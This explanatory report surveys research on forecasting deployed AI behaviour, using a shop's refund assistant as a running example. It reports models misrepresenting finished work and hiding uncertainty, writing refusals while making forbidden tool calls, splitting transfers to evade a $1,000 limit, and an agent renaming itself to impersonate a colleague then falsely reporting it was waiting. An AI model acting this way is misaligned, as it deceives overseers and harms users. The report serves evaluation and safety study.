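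OpenAI now also forecasts changes by comparing one simulation with another, so that a flaw affecting both models equally does not distort the forecast. Using this method, it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, would produce 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but this is only mildly reassuring because the simulation of GPT-5.4 had shown almost none either.

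### The shop's forecast

Suppose the shop wants to replace the model that answers its customers with a new one that, like the old one, can only chat. The shop picks 10,000 customer messages at random from its November logs, deletes everything after each one, and has the new model reply. An employee who reads a sample of the replies notices that the model sometimes offers store credit for a late return, which the policy also forbids. The shop adds this behaviour to its list and writes one grader for store credit and another for refunds.

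The refund grader flags 10 of the new model's 10,000 answers. The shop then replays the old model on the same messages, and the grader flags 25. But in the real November logs, the old model agreed to a forbidden refund in 40 of every 10,000 answers. The simulation therefore understates the old model's rate by a factor of 1.6, perhaps because the live program gives the model each customer's purchase history and the test copy does not. If it understates the new model's rate by the same factor, a better forecast is 10 × 1.6, or 16 per 10,000.

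The new model goes live in January, and the grader flags 24 of the first 10,000 answers.

| Forecast | Rate per 10,000 answers | Factor error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation as it stands | 10 | 24/10 = 2.4 |
| Simulation corrected by the old model's error | 16 | 24/16 = 1.5 |
| No change from the old model | 40 | 40/24 = 1.7 |

All three forecasts were noticeably wrong, but the simulation correctly predicted that wrong refunds would become less common. To find the source of the error, the shop replayed the new model on 10,000 of its own January messages, and the grader flagged 15. The change in customers' messages, with more late returns after Christmas, accounts for a factor of 15/10, or 1.5. The test environment accounts for a factor of 24/15, or 1.6. The product of these two factors is the full error of 2.4.

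With counts this small, some of the error could be chance. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* gives a way to check. Let a and b be the numbers of flagged answers in the two samples, and let k = 1/(1/a + 1/b). If the samples are the same size and the true rates are equal, the factor error will stay below e^(1.645/√k) about 90% of the time. For counts of 10 and 24, k is about 7.1 and the limit is 1.9, so an error of 2.4 is probably not just chance. The two separate parts are both below their limits, which are 2.0 and 1.7. The shop can therefore conclude that its forecast was too low, but it can't yet be confident why.

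The correction worked well here because both models in the example have the same flaw. Real models share flaws less consistently. For the nine kinds of forbidden content that Williams and colleagues compared with hard prompts, the same correction would have improved four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, worsened four and left one unchanged.

### Which conversations to replay

Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates of misbehaviour varied while each earlier model was in use with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more under a single model than between models. The change between models was larger only for the behaviours that varied most. OpenAI also revised the model's standing instructions during these periods, so not all of the variation under a single model came from users.

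This makes the choice of conversations important. The researchers used conversations from a long period, which covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal swings, but they later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. It also means that the actual rates can depend on when they are measured. The rates for GPT-5.4 come from the second and third weeks after its release, and a different two weeks might have made some forecasts look better and others worse.

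People outside the company can't see its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting others publish what they wrote. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer. Predictions from WildChat had an average factor error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

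That is a respectable result for conversations that were two or three years out of date and often trivial. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. When GPT-5.1 answered these messages, calculator hacking still appeared at a rate similar to the real one, even though the models in the original conversations had never done it. An outsider with access to the new model could have discovered the problem this way, but one without access could not.

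Across five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and actual rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The predictions seem to have been worse for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other behaviours, yet they give an average factor error of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six. These figures are hard to reconcile unless a few extreme cases dominate one of the calculations.

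Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for these eight behaviours from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without knowing what they were.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, a test that uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical. This agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison with real use, which only the other companies could make. The judge and the model that the researchers used to check its ranking were both OpenAI models.

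### Limits

Deployment simulation tests one answer at a time, and everything before that answer comes from a conversation with the old model. Suppose the shop's new model responds to a late return by asking the customer to explain the delay. Customers would then send it more hard-luck stories than they sent the old model, so the November logs would underrepresent them. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement. Their experiments were preliminary, though, and the effect could be larger in long tasks, where each step depends on the ones before.

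The method also predicts how often the graders will flag a behaviour, which may differ from how often it occurs. If a grader misses half of all wrong refunds both before and after release, the factor error can be a perfect 1 while the shop loses twice as much money as it expects. Grader error also casts doubt on the results for fabricated facts, one of the worst forecasts for GPT-5.4. OpenAI says its grader for this behaviour is less precise than the others, and suspects that removing personal details from conversations produces false alarms.

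Graders that rely on the model's written reasoning may become less dependable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. If the graders miss the same cases in simulation and real use, the check after release will confirm a forecast that is far too low.

The rates published in the GPT-5.5 system card do not account for the other safeguards around the model, so users of the finished product should see fewer violations. OpenAI also does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

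Finally, old conversations reflect what users believed the old model could do. This is one reason Williams and colleagues warn about models with substantially new abilities. If the shop announces that its assistant can now pay refunds on the spot, customers will start asking for things nobody asked for in November.

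## Predicting the outcome of a single task

An overall failure rate barely helps to predict the outcome of a single task, so a forecaster also needs to know whether an agent keeps failing at the same tasks. Suppose agents A and B each fail 10% of the time. Agent A always fails at the same 10% of tasks and never at the others, while agent B has a 10% chance of failing at each task. A forecaster who knows which tasks agent A fails at can predict all its results, but cannot tell in advance when agent B will fail.

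### Measuring consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, use a score called outcome consistency to tell such agents apart. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of repeated runs, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall score is the average across tasks. For agent A, p is 1 for most tasks and 0 for the rest. Both values give a score of 1, so agent A's overall score is 1. For agent B, p is 0.9 for every task, which gives (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. The lowest possible score is 0, for an agent that succeeds at every task half the time.

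Two runs of the same task end the same way with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the score is twice that probability minus 1. Agent B's score of 0.64 therefore means that two runs end the same way 82% of the time.

The score is a poor measure of rare failures. The shop's model would score 0.996 if it had a 0.1% chance of granting a forbidden refund in every conversation, and 1 if it always failed in the same ten conversations out of 10,000. To tell these cases apart, the shop should replay the ten conversations that went wrong. If most of them go wrong again, the shop can look for what they have in common.

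### Fifteen models, two tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, so the study does not cover the GPT-6 family. They used two tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline's customer service, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the other 24.

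Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. The researchers also had GPT-4o rephrase each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In separate runs, they made tool calls fail or changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

The table uses corrected scores from the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, taken from its pages on GAIA and on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku in τ-bench. The tracker describes corrections for two problems in earlier results. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, and agents could find GAIA's answers, for example on websites that host copies of the test.

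| Model and test | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

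Claude 3 Haiku failed about as often as GPT-5.5 succeeded, and it was nearly as consistent. An agent that always fails gets a consistency score of 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds, so the score doesn't measure quality.

The paper describes five runs per task, but the τ-bench figures for these models are consistent with three. GPT-5.5's scores match 62 successes in 78 runs, with some runs succeeding and others failing on 5 of the 26 tasks. If so, guessing that a second run of a task would end the same way as the first would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 79.5% for always guessing "success". On GAIA, the same method would be right 70 to 75% of the time, depending on whether the score comes from three runs or five, compared with 63% for always guessing "success". One earlier run is therefore useful but far from conclusive evidence even when the task is identical, and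 the shop's next customer will only resemble earlier ones.

### Rephrased instructions

To measure sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues divided the success rate on rephrased tasks by the rate on the originals, and capped the result at 1. On GAIA, the 15 agents scored between 0.66 and 1.00, so the most affected agent succeeded about a third less often when tasks were rephrased. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on GAIA and 1.00 on τ-bench.

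The researchers suggest that τ-bench limits divergence because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense for a given request. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start a different web search, which turns up different pages and causes further divergence.

Wording can affect individual tasks even when the score is 1.00. If rephrasing turned five successes into failures and five failures into successes, the total number of successes would stay the same. The score measures whether a forecast of the success rate will hold under new wording, but a forecast for one particular customer might not hold even if the rate does.

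### Stated confidence

An agent's confidence could help to predict which tasks it has failed. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. The calibration score comes from grouping tasks by stated confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. The score is 1 minus the weighted average of these gaps.

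Discrimination measures whether confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. If Agent B stated 90% confidence after every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination would be 0.5 and its ratings would be useless for deciding which results to check.

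Calibration has improved considerably in newer models. On τ-bench it rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and the best agent on GAIA reached 0.97. Discrimination has improved less. On GAIA it ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, and the agent with the highest success rate had the lowest discrimination. On τ-bench, the tracker's averages imply a mean of about 0.55 across the 15 models, barely better than chance. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, but that figure seems to be based on only 16 failed runs.

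The Brier score combines the two properties. If c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². A forecaster who knew only the overall success rate r and stated it every time would score 1 − r(1 − r), which is given in the last column of the table. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, and the constant forecast would have scored 0.837, so a developer who already knew the agent's success rate would have learned almost nothing more from its ratings. The ratings were somewhat more useful on GAIA. For GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench, the constant forecast would have scored higher than their ratings.

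The agents gave these ratings after finishing the task, so the results do not show whether an agent can predict failure before it starts. The shop could still use such a rating if the agent prepared a refund and rated its confidence before any money moved. An employee could then check the refunds with the lowest ratings, provided that mistakes were more common among them.

### What has improved

Newer models also break fewer rules. GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged at least one violation, such as skipping an identity check or changing a booking without permission, in about 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's τ-bench tasks. It flagged violations in about 5% of GPT-5.2's tasks and 6% of GPT-5.5's. Across the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the mistake the shop is worried about.

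Almost all the agents coped well with faulty tools, but the test was mild. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their original success rate, and the exception, GPT-5.2, kept 62%. The researchers introduced faults, such as time-outs and server errors, into 20% of tool calls. In their published procedure, the test software then retries each faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the agent receives an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do if the shop's order database were down for an hour.

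Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The GAIA results support their conclusion, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than their predecessors. The τ-bench results are more encouraging, with an overall score of 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.89 for GPT-5.5, even though Claude 3 Haiku's robustness of 0.98 left almost no room for improvement. Most of the gain came from the Brier score, and some of that reflects greater ability, since an overconfident agent's predictions of success are wrong less often when it succeeds more often.

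### Larger models and open tasks

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs are more likely to diverge. They did not test this explanation directly, but found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run while varying the order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for similarity in the mix of actions and 0.53 for similarity in their order.

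Part of the pattern arises because weak models fail consistently. The least accurate agent on GAIA succeeded 12.9% of the time and tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. With so few successes, its consistency would have been at least 0.55 even if they had been spread at random across the tasks. But this cannot explain the whole pattern, because agents with success rates of 54.7% and 68.5% on GAIA had consistency scores of 0.76 and 0.84, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.60.

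Open tasks also seem to make behaviour vary more. A τ-bench agent has a fixed set of tools and a database that starts in the same state each time. A GAIA agent searches the live web, where pages can change between runs and small differences can build up over many tool calls. GPT-5.5's consistency score from Princeton, which averages over outcomes, actions and costs, is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

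The advantage of structured tasks is less clear for outcomes alone. Across all 15 models, average outcome consistency was about 0.74 on GAIA and 0.72 on τ-bench, perhaps because the weaker models consistently failed GAIA's harder questions. Discrimination was better on GAIA, at 0.72 on average. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that the two tests differ in difficulty and procedure as well as in structure. An agent's actions and costs will probably vary less in a structured task, but its failures may not be easier to spot.

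### Forecasting from one recorded run

Running every task several times shows how stable an agent is, but it takes several times as much compute. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models, which they call behaviour forecasters, to estimate stability from a single run.

To make the training data, the researchers asked a target model the same question ten times, and each time it wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer. For each run, they recorded the share of the other runs that reached the same answer. They then made a forecaster from a copy of the target model by replacing its usual output with a single number between 0 and 1, and trained it to predict that share from the question, the reasoning and the answer. The trained forecaster needs to read only one run, which takes far less computing than generating another.

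They trained other forecasters to predict which parts of a question mattered. To measure how much each part mattered, they removed one part at a time, ran the target model ten more times, and measured how much less often it gave its original answer. In the shop example, this would be like testing whether the model would still have refused a refund if the customer had not mentioned the delivery date.

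The targets were two small models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. The questions covered math word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles, although Qwen3.5-2B was tested only on the last two. On both prediction tasks, the forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were when reading the same runs. The forecasters were also estimated to use less than a ten-thousandth as much computing power as those models.

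The forecasters had learned from many labelled runs of the target, while the two larger models judged its reasoning without that training, so the comparison does not show that small models are generally better at interpreting reasoning. But it does suggest that the reasoning contains signs of instability that an ordinary reading misses. The forecaster's predictions became worse when Levy and colleagues removed the reasoning from its input, and also when it did not start as a copy of the target model.

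Forecasters could handle new variants of a familiar set of questions without more training. For an entirely different set, they needed up to 600 further training steps on examples from it, and someone has to run the target model repeatedly to label those examples. Even when a forecaster correctly predicts that the model will probably repeat its answer, that answer may be wrong every time. The experiments also did not include agents with tools, which can return different results from one run to the next. A shop that rents a commercial model could not build a forecaster this way because it could not copy the model's internal weights.

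### Forecasting models that have never run

Sometimes a developer has no runs of the new model. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, predict such a model's success rate by finding which actions it assigns high probability and comparing it with models whose success rates they know.

The researchers started with 500 recorded runs by two models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The runs contained 10,388 actions. The researchers showed each of 100 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) the situation before every action and computed the probability that the model would choose that action. If the recorded agent opened a drawer, for example, one model might give that action a probability of 50% and another 5%. No model had to act in the simulation for this step.

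Let ℓₜ be the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to recorded action t, let ℓ̄ be the model's average over all M actions, and let

zₜ = (ℓₜ − ℓ̄) / √M

A model's position on the map is the list of its 10,388 values of z. Subtracting the average removes differences in how much probability models assign to the recorded actions overall, and leaves the pattern of which actions each model assigns relatively high probability in which situations. Models with similar patterns are close together on the map.

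Fujikawa and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two nearly alike models, a standard measure of how differently they would behave when run, is approximately TD²/2. Here D is the distance between the models and T is the average number of steps in a recorded run. The proof also requires the recorded runs to resemble those the models would produce themselves. In a test with eight models, the formula ranked pairs almost exactly as direct measurement did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it typically overestimated the divergence by a factor of 7.5, so the map is better for finding which models are alike than for measuring how much they differ.

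To test the predictions, the researchers hid one model's success rate at a time and estimated it from the other 99. One method used the rates of the nearest models on the map. Another was a regression on the map positions, with or without the model's size. They repeated this for three environments that were not used to make the map: TextWorld (text games), BFCL (calling software functions) and MiniWoB++ (small tasks on web pages). The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual success rates.

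| Environment | Size alone | Nearest models on the map | Regression on map position | Regression on position and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| BFCL | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

In ALFWorld, predictions of a model's success rate on 50 new tasks, based on the nearest models on the map, had a typical error of 9 percentage points. The map also helped in TextWorld and BFCL, but on MiniWoB++ it was no better a predictor than model size. Performance on text-based household tasks is apparently a poor guide to how well a model will handle a web page.

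These environments were new to the map, but the 99 comparison models had already attempted the same tasks in them. The method can therefore make it unnecessary to test one more model, but it cannot predict results in an environment where no model has been tested. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which showed them the last four steps and did no planning.

The map predicts a model's success rate rather than the result of a particular task, but it gives some indication of how the model will approach one. In ALFWorld, models close together on the map tended to act more alike than models with similar success rates. In one task, gemma4-31b, its five nearest neighbours and the five models closest to it in size all succeeded. Four of the neighbours took the same short route as gemma4-31b, while three of the models of similar size took longer ones.

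## What changes when the model is given tools

Once the shop's model can pay refunds itself, the chat-only tests become less informative for three reasons. The model may use a tool to carry out a request it would refuse in conversation. A refund takes several tool calls, so small errors can build up. And the right action now depends on the state of other systems, such as the order database.

### Refusing in words, acting through a tool

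*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading commercial models in simulated workplaces, including a bank, a law firm and a drug company. The models had tools for retrieving and exporting data, and in most runs a user asked for protected data, often with a story meant to persuade the model. A program checked every tool call against fixed rules and separately checked whether the final reply was a refusal. Across the 17,420 runs, the model's standing instructions were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. The table covers the runs with forbidden requests.

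| Model | Forbidden call, neutral instructions | Forbidden call, safety instructions | Forbidden call, instructions encouraging tools | Forbidden call and written refusal, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 8% |
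| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% | 7% |

Every model sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then wrote a refusal. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's. Safety instructions made this less common, but it still happened in 219 runs across the six models.

Claude's rates of forbidden calls were low mostly because it rarely used tools. Under neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models made a forbidden call between 76% and 89% of the time.

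The study compares words and actions within the same run, so it cannot show that having tools made the models less safe. Some of the mismatches may also be less serious than they look, because a model may retrieve data, recognise what it is and decline to pass it on. That would be little help to the shop, because the refund has already gone out by the time the model writes its apology.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) added a comparison without tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmless. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools and a more insistent or manipulative wording. Each model received 384 harmful requests in each version. The researchers counted how often a model that refused a harmful request in plain chat made an unsafe call in the matching version with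 tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Refusal in chat was a poor guide to behaviour with tools. Qwen3-14B and Command R 7B refused at similar rates in chat, but the gap between chat and tool use was about five times as large for Qwen. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its small gap is not a sign of good judgement. Pressure made less difference than tools did.

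The versions with tools also mentioned specific tools, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the prompts identical in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They told two models to handle bank transfers of up to $1,000 each and not to split larger sums to get round the limit. In chat, Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rules. With a transfer tool, it attempted or made a forbidden transfer in 63% of ordinary cases, and in 85% when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. For Mistral 7B the figures were 0% and 76%. In one example, a model that refused in chat to send $2,000 used the tool to send $1,000 twice.

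This comparison is imperfect too, because a model without a transfer tool can give bad advice but can't make a transfer. The paper's account of blocked transfers is also hard to follow. On requests that involved arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers, but completed one in only 41% of cases when the software allowed them. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the blocking, but the software wasn't blocking transfers in the second case.

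### Why refusals weaken

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) best separates the possible causes. The researchers gave eight open-weight models harmful tasks from a public test and moved from chat to tool use in stages. Instructions to behave like an agent, with no tools present, made little consistent difference. Refusals fell when the models could see tools but were told to answer in ordinary English, and fell further when they were told to use the tools. From the first stage to the last, the refusal rate dropped by 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B and by 84.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 10%.

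The presence of tools alone accounted for 23 to 62% of the drop, depending on the model. The range was 35 to 88% when the standing instructions still contained a line about calling tools, which conflicted with the request for plain English. Some of this could be due to a change in how the replies were measured. A language model judged them in the stages without tools, but a program looked for particular tool calls once tools were visible.

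Rodríguez and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity. They took the average difference between a model's internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and scored each new request by how far its internal state lay in the harmful direction. A score built from chat alone still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76 to 91% of the time when the model had tools, so the models' internal activity still carried information about harm. But the threshold for refusal was higher with tools. In chat, the models refused many requests with fairly low harm scores, while with tools they mostly refused only those with high scores.

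Gupta and colleagues built a similar score, which they call a refusal signal. It was weaker in four of their five models when the models had tools, and a weak signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. When they restored the signal to its level in chat, between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls disappeared in four models, and 90% disappeared in Gemma. Most disappeared because the model stopped calling any tool. Of the calls that remained, at least 80% were still unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than which action it takes, and it explains only part of the gap.

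Nobody has established where in training the difference arises. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly rewards harmless text and so affects tool calls only indirectly. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides some evidence that training on text does affect them. The researchers gave seven small open models a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. In a third of the harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal. They then trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none containing tool calls. In three models, calls on harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while calls on harmless requests stayed at about 95% or more. The other four models became much less willing to use the tool for legitimate requests, or started producing malformed calls, so their results provide little evidence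 about refusal.

Nawal and colleagues also show why a forecaster shouldn't count tool calls alone. The total rate of harmful responses is

P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Overall, 67% of Mistral-7B's responses were harmful, even though it fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests. It often answered from memory instead, so the fetch rate alone would make it look safer than it was.

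### Small errors over many steps

If an agent must make N calls and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is p^N. For 100 calls:

- at 99.9% correct per call, 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90
- at 99% correct per call, 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

It is hard to tell these two agents apart with a short test. In 100 separate test calls, the better one would make no mistakes about 90% of the time, and the worse one 37% of the time. But over a task that takes 100 calls, only the better agent usually gets every call right.

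The formula is useful as a warning but forecasts poorly, because errors are rarely independent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent can keep using a wrong ID or a table with a missing filter as though it were correct, producing results that are consistent with one another but wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an older coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They caution that task difficulty may explain part of such a difference, since harder tasks can cause both the first failure and the next.

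Dependence between errors can also make long tasks succeed more often than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent makes no errors in 95% of its runs and gets one call in five wrong in the other 5%. It still gets 99% of its calls right on average, but about 95% of its runs of 100 calls contain no error, instead of the predicted 37%.

Actual success rates can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a test of ten models, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, whereas the formula, which assumes independence, predicts 0.758^4, or 33%. But the average for all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same calculation gives about 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model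 had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If tasks differ in difficulty, the long tasks that an agent completes are mostly easy ones, so the risk can appear to decline even if it is constant or rising within every task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need, which would give every agent a half-life. In 2026 he concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, but success rates alone cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

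Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open models, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. An error rate measured in a short test may therefore underestimate the rate in a long task, even before errors accumulate.

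### Recovering from errors

An agent that notices its mistakes can finish a long task despite making many of them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contains an error, or has failed for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never corrects errors, about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an error, about 64% have not failed. The agent makes errors at the same rate in both cases, so a forecast based on that rate alone would not predict this difference.

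Wang and colleagues had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first mistake typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that the information needed to recover was often available in failed runs. The figures do not give a recovery rate, because the sample excluded runs in which the agents corrected themselves and succeeded.

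In one published record, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Agents recover more readily from mistakes when they receive an explicit error signal. In *ASIWorld* (2026), set in a simulated survival game, most agents eventually overcame explicit errors but overlooked details when no error message appeared. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error in 91% of trials and a plausible but wrong value in 59%. For the shop, a crashed payment system may therefore be less dangerous than one that returns the wrong price.

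### Dependence on other systems

In a chat test, the conversation contains almost everything that determines the right answer. When the model has a refund tool, the right action also depends on facts outside the conversation. If a customer writes "I still haven't had my money", the model has to check the payment system to find out whether the shop has already paid, so two identical conversations can require opposite actions.

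Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured how a single tool response changes an agent's later actions. In a simulated online shop with 16 tools, they replaced the result of one order look-up with an error message, a false order status or a false payment identifier, leaving everything before it unchanged. They then computed the probability that Qwen3-8B would choose each possible action, immediately afterwards and at later steps.

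When the model got an error message instead of an answer, its most likely action changed in 28 cases. In 16 of these it switched to a look-up, usually of the same order, which is a sensible response. When it got a believable but false status, its most likely action changed in 15 cases. It never switched to a look-up, and in nine of these cases it switched to making a change to the shop's records that might be hard to undo. The false payment identifier never changed the most likely action.

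The experiment covered one small model and one kind of shop. It also kept the conversation on a fixed path, so it shows which action the model would probably have taken next, but not how the whole task would have ended.

A more serious problem arises when an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost. An agent that tries again may make the same payment twice. Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 tests of this. In one, leading models repeated an action that was still in progress, or a request that arrived twice, in 56 to 74% of trials. In the other, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a unique key to each request so the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Keys helped agents too, cutting duplicates from 28% to 4% in the first test. But a key computed from a request's wording can fail, because the model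 writes each request afresh and may word the retry differently.

### How far the evidence applies

Most of the detailed measurements come from small open models, because researchers can look inside them. The commercial models in *Mind the GAP* are larger, but one of them, GPT-5.2, has had several successors, and none of these studies covers the GPT-6 family. Newer models may well do better, since Rabanser and colleagues found far fewer broken rules in recent models than in Claude 3 Haiku on the airline tasks described earlier. The exact rates are therefore out of date as forecasts. The gap between words and actions is more likely to generalize, because it appeared in models of very different sizes from many developers and did not shrink with size among the models Gupta and colleagues tested.

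The prompts are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply these numbers to deployment. Most of the studies used requests designed to be harmful, and some added manipulation. Yu and colleagues wrote ordinary business requests but chose situations that would test the rules, and they acknowledge that violations would be rarer in routine use. Few of the shop's customers will pose as administrators. When Nawal and colleagues asked for a harmless summary of the same web pages, all seven models fetched the page at least 95% of the time, so their tool use was quite predictable for harmless requests.

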